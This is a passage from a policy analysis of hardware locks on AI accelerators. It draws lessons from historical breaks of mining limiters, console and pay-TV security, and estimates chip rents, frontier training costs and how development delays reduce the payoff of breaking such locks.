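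Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, identifies a different weakness in the off-switch blocks, which are physically exposed all over the chip with no single tamper-proof boundary around them. The main alternative, one guardian processor inside a hardened enclosure, is easier to protect but gives the attacker a single target. Ansari rates on-chip metering, including Petrie's version, as still needing research, and cites an earlier assessment that found no functional prototypes. The case for the off-switch blocks therefore rests on argument and still needs measurements from people trying to break real ones.

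### Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining

Nvidia has already sold millions of chips with a lock on one kind of computation. In early 2021, gamers couldn't find its gaming cards in stores because people were buying them to mine Ethereum. When Nvidia launched the $329 RTX 3060 that February, it included a limiter that detected Ethereum mining and cut its speed by about half. It extended the limiter to most of its other new gaming cards starting in May. Without the limiter, a miner could have earned several dollars a day with an RTX 3060, so the limiter cost the miner about half of that.

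Nvidia caused the first failure itself in March 2021, less than a month after the launch, when it accidentally released a test driver that removed the mining limit on some RTX 3060 systems. By August, the developers of the mining program NBMiner had found a way to recover about 70% of full speed on limited cards. In May 2022, more than 14 months after the first limited card went on sale, the mining company NiceHash released software that restored full speed.

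By then, unlocking a card was worth less. A fully unlocked RTX 3080, one of the faster cards, would have earned roughly $3.50 a day before electricity, based on Ethereum's price, its daily payments to miners and the size of the network. A miner already getting 70% of that would have gained only about a dollar a day more. At May prices, that extra income would have come to less than $140 per card before Ethereum stopped using miners in September 2022, and Ethereum's price fell by more than half soon after May.

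The limiter therefore delayed some of the payoff until it was nearly worthless, but the partial bypass had already recovered much of the payoff. Both bypasses spread quickly because they were software that anyone could download. Developers of mining programs typically keep a small share of their users' earnings. At 1%, every 100,000 cards earning $3.50 a day would bring the developer $3,500 a day, so a developer could profit from a break that no single gamer would have paid for.

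In February 2022, the hacking group Lapsus$ stole data from Nvidia and demanded that it remove the limiter. The group also claimed to have a bypass for sale, reportedly for $1 million. An operating license would give thieves even more reason to attack the manufacturer, since a stolen signing key could unlock every chip that trusted it.

Nvidia designed the limiter to discourage miners, not to stop a determined state. The limiter also had to detect mining from a program's behavior, just as a chip that limited AI training would have to tell forbidden workloads from permitted ones. A simple operating license wouldn't need to tell workloads apart, because a chip without a valid license would run none of them.

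### Game consoles

Console makers often sell their machines at little or no profit and earn their money from games, so they lock the hardware to prevent customers from running copied games. A new game costs about $60, so a customer who can copy ten saves about $600. Console locks have attracted professional pirates, but also hobbyists who want to run their own programs or enjoy the challenge.

Microsoft launched the first Xbox in November 2001. By the following May, Andrew Huang, then a graduate student at MIT, had published an account of how he extracted its secret key by tapping a connection between two chips, a method similar to the 2025 attacks on servers. Vendors were soon selling Xbox "modchips", small add-on circuits that let ordinary owners run copied games. In 2002, there was also a $200,000 prize for getting Linux to run on the console.

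The security of Sony's PlayStation 3 went unbroken for about four years after the console's 2006 launch. Sony let owners install Linux until April 2010, when it withdrew the feature. By the end of that year, a group called fail0verflow had found a mistake in how Sony signed its software, which allowed others to work out a secret signing key. The group argued that hobbyists had taken a serious interest in the console only after losing Linux. The timing is consistent with that, though pirates were already working on the console for reasons unrelated to Linux.

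The Nintendo Switch's security was broken about 13 months after the console launched in March 2017, when researchers disclosed a flaw in the permanent startup code of its Nvidia processor. Nintendo could correct the flaw in new consoles but not in the roughly 15 million it had already sold. A group called Team Xecuter sold kits for running copied games on the Switch and other consoles until American prosecutors charged its leaders in 2020. One of them, Gary Bowser, was sentenced to 40 months in prison.

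Drawing on lessons from its earlier consoles, Microsoft designed the Xbox One, launched in November 2013, to make physical attacks unprofitable rather than impossible. Tony Chen, an engineer who worked on its security, said in a 2019 talk, *Guarding Against Physical Attacks*, that the team wanted an attack to cost more than about ten games, or $600 per console, so that modchips would have no market. From 2016, Microsoft also let owners run their own programs in a developer mode, which gave hobbyists less reason to attack the console's security.

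The Xbox One launched in 2013, and no public break of a retail console appeared for more than ten years. In 2024, a researcher using the name carrot_c4k3 released one that gave partial control of the system but didn't allow copied games. In March 2026, Markus Gaasedelen demonstrated a much deeper break of the original 2013 model. His attack relied on disturbing the chip's power supply, and Microsoft cannot patch the flaw.

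The Xbox One is the strongest evidence that raising the per-device cost and offering a lawful alternative can work together, although nobody can say how much each contributed to its long survival. Gaasedelen finally broke it in 2026, when Microsoft had long since replaced the console and there was very little money in unlocking it, so it is risky to rely too heavily on economics to deter attackers.

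### Pay television

Satellite broadcasters faced organized pirates before console makers did. The signal reaches every roof in a region, so the broadcaster scrambles it and gives each subscriber a smart card that unscrambles the channels they have paid for. A working pirate card could save a household hundreds of dollars a year, and one pirate could sell the same method to thousands of households.

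The American broadcaster DirecTV launched in 1994, and pirates were selling working cards within about two years. DirecTV replaced its cards, and pirates broke the next type too. On January 21, 2001, a week before the Super Bowl, DirecTV sent a satellite signal that permanently disabled most of the hacked cards of that type, according to reports at the time. The following year it began issuing a new card, and no break for it became widely available. Many pirates moved to its competitor, Dish Network, whose cards were easier to break.

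DirecTV had two advantages that the manufacturer of a smuggled AI chip would lack. A pirate card worked only while it received the broadcast, so DirecTV could reach it at any time, whereas an unlocked accelerator can run in a data center with no connection to its manufacturer. Smart cards are also cheap enough to replace in millions of homes after a break, but no manufacturer could afford to replace a million AI chips at $70,000 each.

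Competitors also had a reason to break the cards. In 2002, the French broadcaster Canal+ sued NDS, a rival maker of card systems, for over $1 billion, alleging that an NDS laboratory had extracted the software from Canal+'s cards and that NDS had then helped pirates obtain it. NDS denied this, and Canal+ dropped the case after NDS's parent company agreed to buy Canal+'s Italian television business, so no court ruled on the claim. If the allegation was true, NDS paid for the break and let pirates have the result for free.

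Television piracy continued after the cards improved. Pirates learned to share the codes from one valid card with many households over the internet, and later to stream the unscrambled programs. Both methods worked with a valid card, so pirates no longer had to break one.

### How AI chips differ

Consoles and graphics cards are cheap enough for hobbyists to ruin a few while looking for a flaw. A server with eight leading accelerators costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, which means far fewer people can experiment on one. A lock on an AI chip might therefore go unbroken for longer than a console lock of the same quality. Outsiders could also infer less about its strength from how long it lasted, since fewer people would have tried to break it.

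The high value of each AI chip makes tampering harder to deter. Microsoft could discourage modchips by making an attack cost more than $600 per console. In the worked example, an attacker would save money even if each unlocked chip cost $374,000, more than 600 times as much. An attacker with that much at stake can hire specialists and use methods that would be too expensive to justify for a console.

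A consumer break also has to be simple enough for many people to use, which exposes it to the manufacturer and the police. The owner of 10,000 accelerators could develop a break and use it only in its own buildings, without needing to sell or publish it. The history of consumer locks contains mostly breaks that spread, because those are the ones people heard about.

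## What are accelerator-hours and training runs worth?

The worked example assumed that an unlocked chip was worth more than $375,000 to its user. A real estimate can start from the hourly price companies pay to rent accelerators.

### Why one chip has many rents

In October 2026, posted on-demand prices for an hour on one H100 ranged from $1.99 to $12.29, according to IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025, since updated). Runpod, a neocloud, charged the least, for the plug-in card version of the chip on machines run by independent hosts. Microsoft charged the most, for a chip in an eight-accelerator server. Lambda and CoreWeave, two other neoclouds, charged $3.99 and $6.16, while Amazon charged $6.88 and Google $11.06.

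Hardware explains some of this range because the plug-in card is slower than the version that manufacturers mount in large servers. The largest cloud companies, known as hyperscalers, also sell storage, security and support alongside the chips, and customers who already store data with them may pay extra to avoid moving it. But few large customers pay their list prices. Google's rate falls from $11.06 to about $4.86 with a three-year commitment.

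The length of the commitment matters as much as the provider. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), by a research firm that tracks the chip industry, divides the market into three parts:

- Short-term rentals last less than three months. They include on-demand service, which a customer can start and stop at will, and spot service, which is cheaper because the provider can take the chip back.
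- Mid-term contracts run from three months to about three years. Smaller AI developers and other businesses negotiate them privately with the provider, often paying part of the price in advance.
- Long-term contracts run for four or five years. AI companies use them to reserve whole clusters of roughly 24,000 to 48,000 accelerators or more, and the provider can borrow against the promised income to build the cluster.

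On-demand providers usually set a price and keep it for months. When demand rises, the chips sell out first and the price goes up later. A posted price can therefore stay the same during a shortage, even though nobody can rent chips at that price. Contract prices respond sooner because the two sides negotiate each one, but few are public.

### Rents in 2025 and 2026

SemiAnalysis tracks those private deals by surveying more than 100 providers, buyers and brokers every month and checking their answers against actual transactions, a few of which it arranges itself. Its index for one-year H100 contracts rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Each figure is the midpoint of the range that covers the middle half of the market, which was $1.45 to $1.95 in October and $2.00 to $2.70 in March.

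The rise in H100 rents surprised many people in the industry, who had expected rents to keep falling as the newer Blackwell chips arrived. Demand for AI coding tools and image and video generation absorbed the new supply, and rising memory prices made servers more expensive, which led some operators to delay new clusters.

SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* describes a broader hourly average that combines posted prices with the contract survey and gives hyperscalers extra weight. That average fell from $2.84 to $2.80 between October and March, while the one-year contract price rose by 38%. On-demand H100s had been sold out since February, so many of the posted prices in the average were for chips that customers couldn't get.

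Indexes for newer chips differ even more. The data company Silicon Data priced the B200, an earlier Blackwell chip than the B300, at just under $5 at the start of 2026 and at $5.50 to $5.80 by August, according to UDN's *算力仍缺、輝達舊款GPU 租賃價不降反升* (2026). Tunguz (2026), a venture capitalist, used an index from the company Ornn that put the B200 at only $2.31 in early March and $4.95 in late April. Ornn tracks spot prices, while Silicon Data (2025) tracks on-demand prices and adjusts for location, cluster size and the links between chips. Both indexes rose, but using Silicon Data's instead of Ornn's in early March could have doubled the estimated value of an unlocked B200.

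Prices kept rising into the autumn. B200 rents had risen 120% since January and H100 rents 35%, according to Ornn data reported in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. Gopal and Jayaprakash's *Nebius hikes AI cloud prices again as demand for computing power soars* reports that the neocloud Nebius raised its on-demand rates by 17% to 21% on October 1, its second increase in three months.

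Some B300 prices then fell in November, after the United States restricted remote access by Chinese companies. Data centers in Asia that had counted on Chinese customers began offering spare capacity to Americans, according to The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand*. The startup Liquid Compute's index, which tracks more than 200 data center companies, fell from $7.72 at the end of October to $7.19 in late November. It had been $4.55 a year earlier.

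The table gives the most recent figures. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (2026) takes the median of prices posted by dozens of providers. Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* reports Nebius's new price list, and EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives an "implied" price without explaining the calculation.

| Source | Date (2026) | H100 | B200 | B300 | What it measures |
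|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarı, on-demand | Early November | $3.92 | $7.99 | $9.32 | Median posted price |
| Sarı, reserved | November 2 | $3.26 | – | $5.02 | Median posted price, mixing different commitment lengths |
| Nebius, from Asianet Newsable | October 1 | $4.50 | $8.50 | $9.50 | One neocloud's on-demand list price |
| Liquid Compute, from The Business Times | Late November | – | – | $7.19 | Index covering over 200 companies |
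| EconoTimes | November 28 | – | $9.52 | $10.85 | "Implied" price |

The B300 figures range from $5.02 to $10.85. Liquid Compute's $7.19 is near the middle and a reasonable working figure, but the uncertainty is large enough to change the result of many comparisons. More consistent data may come from S&P Global Energy, whose Platts service has long published reference prices for commodities. It recently began daily price assessments for four Nvidia chips that separate on-demand from interruptible service.

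### From gross rent to net value

An attacker would keep only part of that rent, because a chip needs electricity, space in a cooled building, network equipment, storage and technicians, and earns nothing while idle. The table below leaves out the price of the chip itself, which is already in the break-even formula.

According to SemiAnalysis, a 50-megawatt cluster holds about 24,000 GB300 accelerators, the version of the B300 for large racks. This gives a power requirement of roughly 2.1 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the supporting equipment. The other costs in this table are assumptions, since they vary widely by country and building.

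| | One B300 for a year | 10,000 B300s for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Gross rent at $7.19 an hour | $63,000 | $630 million |
| Idle time, 20% of hours | −$12,600 | −$126 million |
| Electricity at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour | −$1,500 | −$15 million |
| Hosting at $150 per kilowatt per month | −$3,800 | −$38 million |
| Networking, storage, repairs and staff | −$6,000 | −$60 million |
| **Net value** | **about $39,000** | **about $390 million** |

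On these assumptions, the attacker keeps a little over 60% of the gross rent. As a rough check, CafeF's *Cơn khát GPU AI có dấu hiệu hạ nhiệt* (2026) reports that New Street Research expects long-run gross margins of 40% to 50% in AI cloud computing. Cloud companies normally count chip depreciation as a cost. If the attacker did the same, spreading the price of a $70,000 chip over five years, the margin in the table would be about 50% of the rent collected.

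Doubling the price of electricity would lower the net value by less than 4%. The rental price matters far more. The net value is about $24,000 a year at Sarı's reserved price for the B300 and $54,000 at the on-demand price. The $24,000 figure is somewhat too low, because a customer with a contract usually pays for idle hours too. If the customer paid for every hour, the net value would be about $33,000. With the other assumptions unchanged, an H100 that rents for $3.92 an hour and draws about 1.4 kilowatts would be worth about $18,000 a year.

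An attacker who rented out unlocked chips would probably earn less than the market rate, because customers would worry about losing the service if the authorities seized the hardware or the manufacturer found a way to disable it. That risk makes the service more like spot capacity, which Sarı found was about 46% cheaper than on-demand capacity for the newest chips. Banks would also be reluctant to lend against the rental contracts. An attacker who used the chips for its own work would avoid these problems, and each chip would be worth the rent the attacker would otherwise have paid.

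In the worked example, an attacker who wanted 1,000 chips paid $100,000 for each working one. At a rent of $39,000 a year, the attacker would need more than two and a half years to recover that, even if rents didn't fall as the chips aged. Someone who could rent chips without restriction would have little reason to tamper with smuggled ones at that price. An attacker who expects each chip to be worth $375,000 must be counting value that ordinary rent doesn't reflect.

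### When the buyer is barred from the market

A rent index records what companies pay for compute when they are allowed to rent it. The rent is also the most such a company should pay for the same compute from an unlocked chip. For a company that can't rent, the compute may be worth much more than that.

Even permitted customers often value compute above its price. SemiAnalysis argues that if AI tools return five to ten times what they cost, rents could rise a long way before demand fell. That estimate comes partly from the firm's experience with its own software and may not hold for other businesses. But customers who profit greatly from compute generally pay the same rent as those who barely find it worthwhile, so the rent understates what the most profitable users would lose if a government barred them from renting it.

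The November restrictions made the index still more misleading for the companies they affected. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* explains that a supplier now needs a license to provide chips to any data center abroad that gives Chinese companies access to more than about 760 H100s' worth of compute. Liquid Compute's B300 price fell partly because those companies were leaving the market, even though they still wanted the chips. Anyone who used the index to judge their incentive to tamper would have concluded that the incentive had weakened just as their legal options were disappearing.

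Some of the rationing doesn't show up in prices. Nvidia has reportedly told its cloud partners that at least 51% of their services must go to non-Chinese firms, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, although the company has neither confirmed nor denied this. A provider could therefore have no capacity for a Chinese developer at the posted rate. The same report describes a proposal to charge the Chinese developer Moonshot 30% to 50% more upfront than a non-Chinese customer. Purchase prices suggest a much larger gap, since B300 systems that sell for about $600,000 elsewhere reportedly sold for $2.8 million in China.

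Below the licensing threshold, market rent is still a fair guide to what compute is worth. A Chinese laboratory that needs 100 accelerators for an experiment may be able to rent them abroad, so it has little reason to pay to break the chips' controls. Rent becomes a poor guide when a barred company wants thousands of chips, which is also when the fixed cost of a break is lowest per chip.

### What a frontier training run costs

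Training a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, is the largest single use of compute that a barred developer might want. Published costs for such training runs can differ by a factor of ten or more, partly because they include different expenses.

In its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the Chinese developer DeepSeek gave one of the narrowest estimates of training cost. It multiplied 2.8 million chip-hours by an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour and got $5.6 million. The chips were H800s, which are versions of the H100 that Nvidia made for China with slower links between chips. DeepSeek said the figure left out earlier research and experiments, but many news reports treated it as the full cost of developing the model.

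Cottier, Rahman and colleagues used a broader measure in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (2024). They counted electricity and the value the hardware lost during training, and found that the cost of the largest runs had grown about 2.4 times a year since 2016. At that rate, the largest runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027. They also estimated the full development cost of a few well-known models, including GPT-4. Staff made up 29% to 49% of the total, and electricity 2% to 6%.

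Experiments can use more compute than the final training run. The research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, mostly on experiments and unreleased models. An attacker who unlocked just enough chips for one final run would still need to know which design to train. It could learn some of that from published research or a rival's leaked methods, but would have to run experiments to learn the rest.

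For a specific example, Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 operations to train Grok 4, which it released in July 2025. Suppose an attacker repeats that computation on B300s that each sustain 10^15 operations a second:

- 5 × 10^26 operations ÷ 10^15 operations a second = 5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 139 million chip-hours
- 139 million chip-hours ÷ 2,400 hours (100 days) = about 58,000 chips
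- 139 million chip-hours × $7.19 = about $1 billion

The assumed speed of 10^15 operations a second is plausible, though slightly optimistic. Nvidia's specifications imply that a B300 peaks at about 2.25 × 10^15 operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic commonly used for training, not counting the speedup from skipping zeros. The assumed speed is 44% of that peak. Meta reported sustaining 38% to 43% when it trained its largest Llama 3 model on H100s. At 40%, the same run would need about 154 million chip-hours and cost $1.1 billion. Using 8-bit arithmetic for much of the work could lower that cost, because it doubles the chip's peak speed.

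The rental price is less certain than the speed. Renting 139 million chip-hours would cost about $700 million at Sarı's reserved price and $1.5 billion at the price EconoTimes reported. Epoch AI's own estimate for Grok 4 was about $490 million, which reflects the lower hardware costs of 2025. Developers seldom disclose how much compute they use for newer models, but the leading models probably needed more than Grok 4 did.

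None of these figures measures what the finished model is worth. A permitted customer would pay a billion dollars for the compute, or about $17,000 per chip for 100 days, the same as for renting the chips for any other purpose. A training run adds to the value of unlocked chips only if the model is worth more than the compute and other resources that went into it. The model's value could range from almost nothing, if it performed slightly worse than a free competitor, to many times its cost, if it attracted millions of paying users.

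### Why value rises unevenly with cluster size

Someone with 50 unlocked B300s can rent them out or run a finished model on them, and each additional server brings in roughly the same income. Training a frontier model in any useful time requires far more chips. The next table shows, for clusters of different sizes, how long the Grok 4 computation would take if every chip worked at full efficiency and how much net rent the chips could earn in 100 days.

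| Unlocked B300s | Time to perform 5 × 10^26 operations | Net rent in 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 317 years | $0.5 million |
| 1,000 | 16 years | $11 million |
| 10,000 | 19 months | $107 million |
| 58,000 | 100 days | $620 million |

A model that took 16 years to train would be obsolete long before it was finished, so a frontier run adds nothing to the value of the first thousand chips. They are worth only what they can earn in other ways. If a model trained in 100 days earned its developer $3 billion after all costs except the chips and the break, the 58,000 chips would be worth about $52,000 each over that period, nearly five times their net rent. The $20 million fixed cost from the worked example would add only about $345 per chip.

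A better way to estimate v for a training run is therefore to divide the whole cluster's value to the attacker by the number of chips in it. A defender who kept most chips locked could prevent a frontier run even if attackers unlocked a few thousand. Those chips could still be rented out, so the same lock might not stop a reseller.

The threshold isn't sharp. If an attack on 58,000 chips ruined a tenth of them, training would take 111 days instead of 100, a delay many developers could accept. An attacker may also already have other chips. With 20,000 ungoverned B300s, the computation would take 289 days, and unlocking another 10,000 would shorten it to 193. Those 10,000 could be worth far more to that attacker than to one with no other chips, provided it could connect all 30,000 in one cluster.

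Accelerators can be difficult to connect, and a slow chip can hold up a training run just as a slow link can. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* reports that xAI could not train Grok efficiently on its Colossus 1 cluster, which has more than 220,000 Nvidia accelerators of different types. SpaceX, which has since absorbed xAI, leased the cluster to the AI developer Anthropic, mainly for running finished models. HotHardware's *Anthropic Inks Massive SpaceX Compute Deal Ahead of $2 Trillion IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month for this cluster and some newer chips elsewhere. A large cluster of mismatched chips can therefore earn a lot of rent even if it is poorly suited to frontier training. An attacker who assembled a cluster from several smuggled shipments might have the same problem.

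Well-connected chips seem to rent at a premium. According to IntuitionLabs, Lambda charges $3.99 per H100-hour for a single eight-chip server but $5.54 to $6.16 for clusters of 16 or more, even though cluster customers must commit for at least two weeks. EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX’s Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026) reports that Elon Musk said in November 2026 that deployments of about 5,000 accelerators or fewer were becoming cheaper while some tightly connected clusters were becoming more expensive. Musk was describing his own company's product, so his account should be treated with some caution.

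Other prices show the opposite pattern. SpaceX recently cut its short-term rate for small Blackwell clusters from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12. According to CafeF, New Street thinks the cut merely brought small customers' prices closer to what large customers already paid. Large customers tend to get volume discounts but pay a premium for fast connections, and a single hourly price includes both effects.

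How large a cluster an attacker needs also depends on how close to the frontier it wants to be. DeepSeek trained V3 in about two months on 2,048 H800s, and the model competed with leading American models of the time. An attacker willing to stay a year or two behind the frontier might need only a few thousand unlocked chips. By contrast, 760 H100s, about as many as Chinese companies can use in a foreign data center before the licensing rule applies, would take about 50 years to repeat the computation used to train Grok 4, running at 40% of their peak speed.

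Changes in training methods may weaken the threshold further. Developers now devote much of their compute to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and learns from the attempts that score well. Generating these attempts is similar to serving ordinary users, so servers with slower connections between them can share much of the work. Researchers have also trained smaller models across several distant data centers. If these methods work as well for the largest models, unlocked chips in several buildings could contribute to a frontier run, without an attacker having to gather tens of thousands of them in one place.

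## How much payoff is lost while a break is being developed?

The break-even condition uses a single number, v, for the value of an unlocked chip. But an attacker may need months or years to develop a break, and in the meantime the chip ages and better ones go on sale. Only the value that remains once the break works can repay the cost of the break. A lock that is sure to fail eventually could still deter attackers, as long as it holds until the chip is worth little.

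How much value remains depends partly on how long an AI chip lasts, which investors have been arguing about for the past year. They often mix up three things. Physical wear eventually stops a chip from working. Accounting depreciation spreads the chip's purchase price over the years a company expects to use it. Economic obsolescence is the point at which a working chip is no longer worth running.

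### Physical wear

BGR's *The Reason Why Data Center GPUs Have Such Short Lifespans* repeats a claim by an unnamed Google architect that heavily used chips last only one to three years. In the same article, Amin Vahdat, Google's chief technologist for AI infrastructure, says the company still keeps its own seven- and eight-year-old accelerators fully busy.

Another common claim, that 9% of H100s fail each year, comes from a misreading. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, faulty chips and memory interrupted the work 220 times in 54 days. Zeoli (2026) points out in *How Long Does a GPU Last?* that these were interruptions, not replacements, and that a restart fixes most memory errors. On Delta, an American research supercomputer, technicians replaced 0.36% of the A100s and 0.82% of the H100s per year. That was only six cards, so the H100 rate is very uncertain, but even a rate five times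 as high would leave most chips working after five years.

Operators of the French supercomputer Jean Zay use their accelerators intensively for five or six years and then move them to lighter work for several more, according to *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026). Physical wear is therefore unlikely to ruin an attacker's chips before a break is ready.

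### The dispute over useful life

*GPU Depreciation Explained* (Sean, 2026) takes the figures below from the companies' latest annual reports. None of the companies lists AI accelerators separately, so the figures also cover ordinary servers.

| Company | Accounting life of servers | Most recent change |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Six years, but five for some equipment | Cut some equipment from six years to five in January 2025 |
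| Meta | 5 to 5.5 years | Raised most equipment to 5.5 years in January 2025 |
| Alphabet | Generally six years | None in the latest report |
| Microsoft | Two to six years | None in the latest report |
| CoreWeave | Six years | Raised from five years in January 2023 |

Amazon and Meta changed their estimates of how long servers last in opposite directions on the same day. Amazon attributed its change to the faster pace of technology, particularly in AI, in a filing reproduced in Hudson Labs' *Amazon Server and Networking Equipment Useful Life Changes*. Amazon's shorter estimate added $1.4 billion to its depreciation in 2025, while Meta's longer estimate reduced its own by $2.9 billion. ServerNews' *Microsoft увеличила срок службы ЦОД до 25 лет* reports that Microsoft's revision in late 2026 applied to buildings and data centers, not servers.

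The investor Michael Burry thinks all these schedules are too long. He argues that the chips' economic life is two to three years and that the big cloud companies will therefore overstate their earnings by about $176 billion from 2026 to 2028, according to the National Law Review. Nvidia replied that its customers depreciate the chips over four to six years because the chips stay useful that long. In October 2026, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, who has an interest in buyers believing that the chips last, claimed eight years or more, according to the Russian technology site iXBT (*Nvidia*, 2026).

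Part of the disagreement is about what counts as obsolete. The investment researcher Chris Brightman, whose analysis Fortune (2026) describes, considers a chip obsolete when its revenue no longer covers its purchase price, running costs and cost of capital. That test suits someone deciding whether to buy a chip. An attacker who already has one will keep using it as long as it earns more than it costs to run, unless selling it would bring in more. Amazon charged $4.10 an hour for an A100 in 2020. Zeoli found that the chip now rents for $1.02 to $1.58 an hour and costs about $0.40 an hour to run, so at six years old it still earns roughly three times its running costs.

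A cloud company short of electricity may retire a chip earlier, because a newer one would earn more from the same power. An attacker barred from buying newer chips can't upgrade, so a chip's economic life may be longest for the people with the most reason to tamper with it.

Resale prices are mixed evidence of how quickly AI chips lose value. *DumpsterCluster* (2026) reports that by March 2026 an almost eight-year-old V100 sold on eBay for $60, 99.4% below its original price, and an almost six-year-old A100 for $1,900, 84% below. The A100 had still kept about 16% of its price, whereas a six-year accounting schedule would have left it with 3%. The newer B200 was selling for 158% of its launch price in September, about a year after it became widely available, according to Silicon Data figures in TecnoAndroid's *NVIDIA B200*. The accounting professor Shivaram Rajgopal warns that the market for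 used AI chips is thin and that shortages and gluts can make its prices misleading (Rajgopal (2026), in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*).

### The value left after a delay

Let r(t) be the net rent that a chip earns per year at age t, after allowing for idle time and running costs. If the break is ready after T years and the chip's economic life ends after L years, the remaining value is the sum of all the net rent still to come:

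**V(T) = ∫ r(t) dt, from t = T to t = L**

Suppose a chip earns $5 net for each hour of use, is in use 80% of the time and has a five-year economic life. It starts out earning $5 × 0.8 × 8,760 hours = $35,040 a year, which is close to the $39,000 estimated earlier for a B300. Suppose also that its net rent declines continuously at 30% a year, so that after one year it is about 74% of what it was. The formula then becomes

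**V(T) = ($35,040 / 0.3) × (e^(−0.3T) − e^(−1.5))**

If rents fall over time, the chip is worth about $91,000 at the start and $38,000 after two years, so a two-year delay removes 58% of the payoff. If rents stayed flat, it would be worth $175,000 at the start and $105,000 after two years, and the same delay would remove only 40%. The delay removes a larger share when rents are falling because the attacker misses the early years, when rents are highest.

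The next table shows the share of the payoff lost after different delays, and adds a case in which rents rise continuously at 20% a year.

| Time to develop the break | Rents fall 30% a year | Flat rents | Rents rise 20% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 18% | 10% | 6% |
| 1 year | 33% | 20% | 13% |
| 2 years | 58% | 40% | 29% |
| 3 years | 76% | 60% | 48% |
| 4 years | 90% | 80% | 71% |

Christopher Tarnovsky spent six months breaking the Infineon security chip. If rents are falling, a delay that long would remove 18% of the payoff. A delay of 14 months, about as long as Nvidia's mining limiter lasted before NiceHash fully defeated it, would remove 38%. A four-year delay, as with the PlayStation 3, would remove 90%.

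The dispute over useful life affects these results less when rents are falling than when they are flat, because the later years contribute so little to the payoff. With falling rents, a two-year delay removes 76% of the payoff if chips last three years, which is closer to Burry's view, and 50% if they last Huang's eight years. With flat rents, the same delay removes 67% over a three-year life and 25% over an eight-year life.

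A decline of 30% a year fits the H100's first three years reasonably well. According to Zeoli, it rented for more than $8 an hour in the summer of 2023 and $2.75 in September 2026, a continuously compounded decline of roughly a third per year. He estimates that an H100 bought in late 2023 will earn about $101,000 after running costs over six years, half of it in the first two. The A100's rent fell more slowly, by about 18% a year.

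Attackers don't always bear this whole loss, because they can wait to buy the chips until the break is ready. In the worked example, with a chip price of $70,000, each working chip costs about $80,000 before fixed costs. If v is $91,000, the attacker has $11,000 left per chip and needs about 1,800 chips to recover the $20 million fixed cost. Two years later, v is $38,000, so an attacker who still had to pay $70,000 would lose money on every chip. But if the purchase price had also fallen by 58%, the attacker would have about $3,200 left per chip and would need more than 6,000 chips to break even. The delay would make the break unattractive to smaller attackers, but a large one might still pursue it.

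### What happened to older chips in 2026

GPU rents rose in 2026, so anyone who planned in January on a 30% decline would have been badly wrong by autumn. H200 rents had risen 160% by October, according to Ornn data reported by Asianet Newsable, and even the six-year-old A100 cost more to rent than at the start of the year. iXBT's *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026) puts the A100's rise at 9%. For the H100, iXBT gives a rise of 54% and Asianet Newsable gives 35%, although both articles rely on Ornn. SemiAnalysis found that some customers were renewing H100 contracts at the rates they had agreed to two or three years earlier, which is an example of the flat-rent case.

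Mark Zuckerberg, whose company owns one of the largest collections of Nvidia chips, said in October that an H100 was worth more than a year earlier (Feeley, 2026, *Millions Watched Zuckerberg Sip A Guinness. Nobody Heard What He Said Next*). But Sarı found that the median posted rent for the oldest chips, those released before 2020, fell from $1.77 to $1.06 between October 2024 and November 2026.

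In a rising market, an attacker loses little by waiting. If rents rose 20% a year for five years, the chip in the example would still be worth about $215,000 after a two-year delay, more than it would be worth new if rents stayed flat. Rents are unlikely to rise for five straight years, though. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* argues that a glut can make resale values collapse and that each new generation of chips, arriving every 12 to 18 months, lowers the price of the previous one. After the November export rule, an unusual number of used B300s appeared for sale outside China, according to a Goldman Sachs note quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Nvidia B300 Servers Hit $3 Million In China's Grey Market* (2026).

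But a glut in Texas or Malaysia doesn't make old chips less scarce for a company that can't buy there. Export controls keep out the newer chips that would push down the value of old ones, so an old chip can stay valuable to a barred buyer. A government that relies on delay should therefore use rents and prices in the attacker's market to estimate how much payoff is lost, because they may still be rising there after they have fallen elsewhere.

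### Head starts

These calculations all assume that the attacker starts from nothing on the day the chip goes on sale. But chip designers reuse much of each generation's design in the next, including startup code and security processors, so flaws may carry over too. In 2019, a researcher published a flaw in the permanent startup code of Apple's phone chips that affected every generation from 2011 to 2017. The flaw used to break the Nintendo Switch's security was also present in earlier Nvidia processors. In 2025, researchers disclosed a weakness in Nvidia's attestation that affects both the Hopper and Blackwell generations of AI chips.

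If a break takes two years to develop on one generation but only six months to adapt to the next, the share of the payoff lost drops from 58% to 18%, assuming rents fall. If the old method works unchanged, the attacker can unlock the new chips on the day they arrive and loses none of the payoff. The attacker also avoids paying most of the fixed cost again. Redesigning the lock for every generation would prevent some of this, but each redesign could introduce new mistakes, and outsiders would have less time to find them before the chips shipped.

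An attacker might also get a chip early. Manufacturers have to give sample hardware to server makers and some large customers months before general sale so that these companies can design and test their systems. An attacker who obtained a sample eight months before general sale and needed 14 months to break it would delay the payoff by only six months. Stolen design files could give a similar advantage without any hardware.

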